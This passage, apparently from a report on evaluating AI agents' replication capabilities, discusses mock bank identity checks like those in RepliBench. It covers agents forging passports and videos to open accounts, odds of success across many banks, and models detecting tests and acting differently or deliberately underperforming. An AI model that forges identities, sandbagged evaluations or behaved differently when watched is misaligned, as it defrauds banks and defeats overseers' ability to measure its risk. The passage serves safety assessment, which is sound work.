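An imitation bank, like the simplified checks in RepliBench, may be easier to fool than a real one. But testing an agent against one imitation bank can also understate the danger, because a real agent could apply to many banks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting an account at each of 50 providers. If the outcomes were independent, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one account. The real figure would be lower, because providers often buy the same checking software and may share information about fraud, but it could still be far above 2%.

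Models may also detect that the bank isn't real, since an unfamiliar name and a lack of other customers are obvious clues. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no explicit reasoning about doing so, but in a few cases a model detected that it was in a test and acted differently. A model that infers it is in a test might forge a passport only because nobody would be harmed, or refuse because testers are watching. The assessor can't easily tell which way this biases the result.

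Assessors could get better evidence by working with a company that sells identity checks to banks. The agent would produce its forged document and video, and the company would run them through a separate copy of the software it uses on real applicants, one that can't open accounts. This would show whether the forgery fools a current commercial check. The test wouldn't cover the bank's own staff or any questions they might ask later.

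Without such a test, an assessor should report the result of a mock check as a range. If the 0.05 in the worked example could be anything from 0.01 to 0.2, an agent that starts with no identity has between a 0.3% and a 6% chance of success. An agent that starts with a borrowed account still has a 30% chance, because it never takes the mock check.
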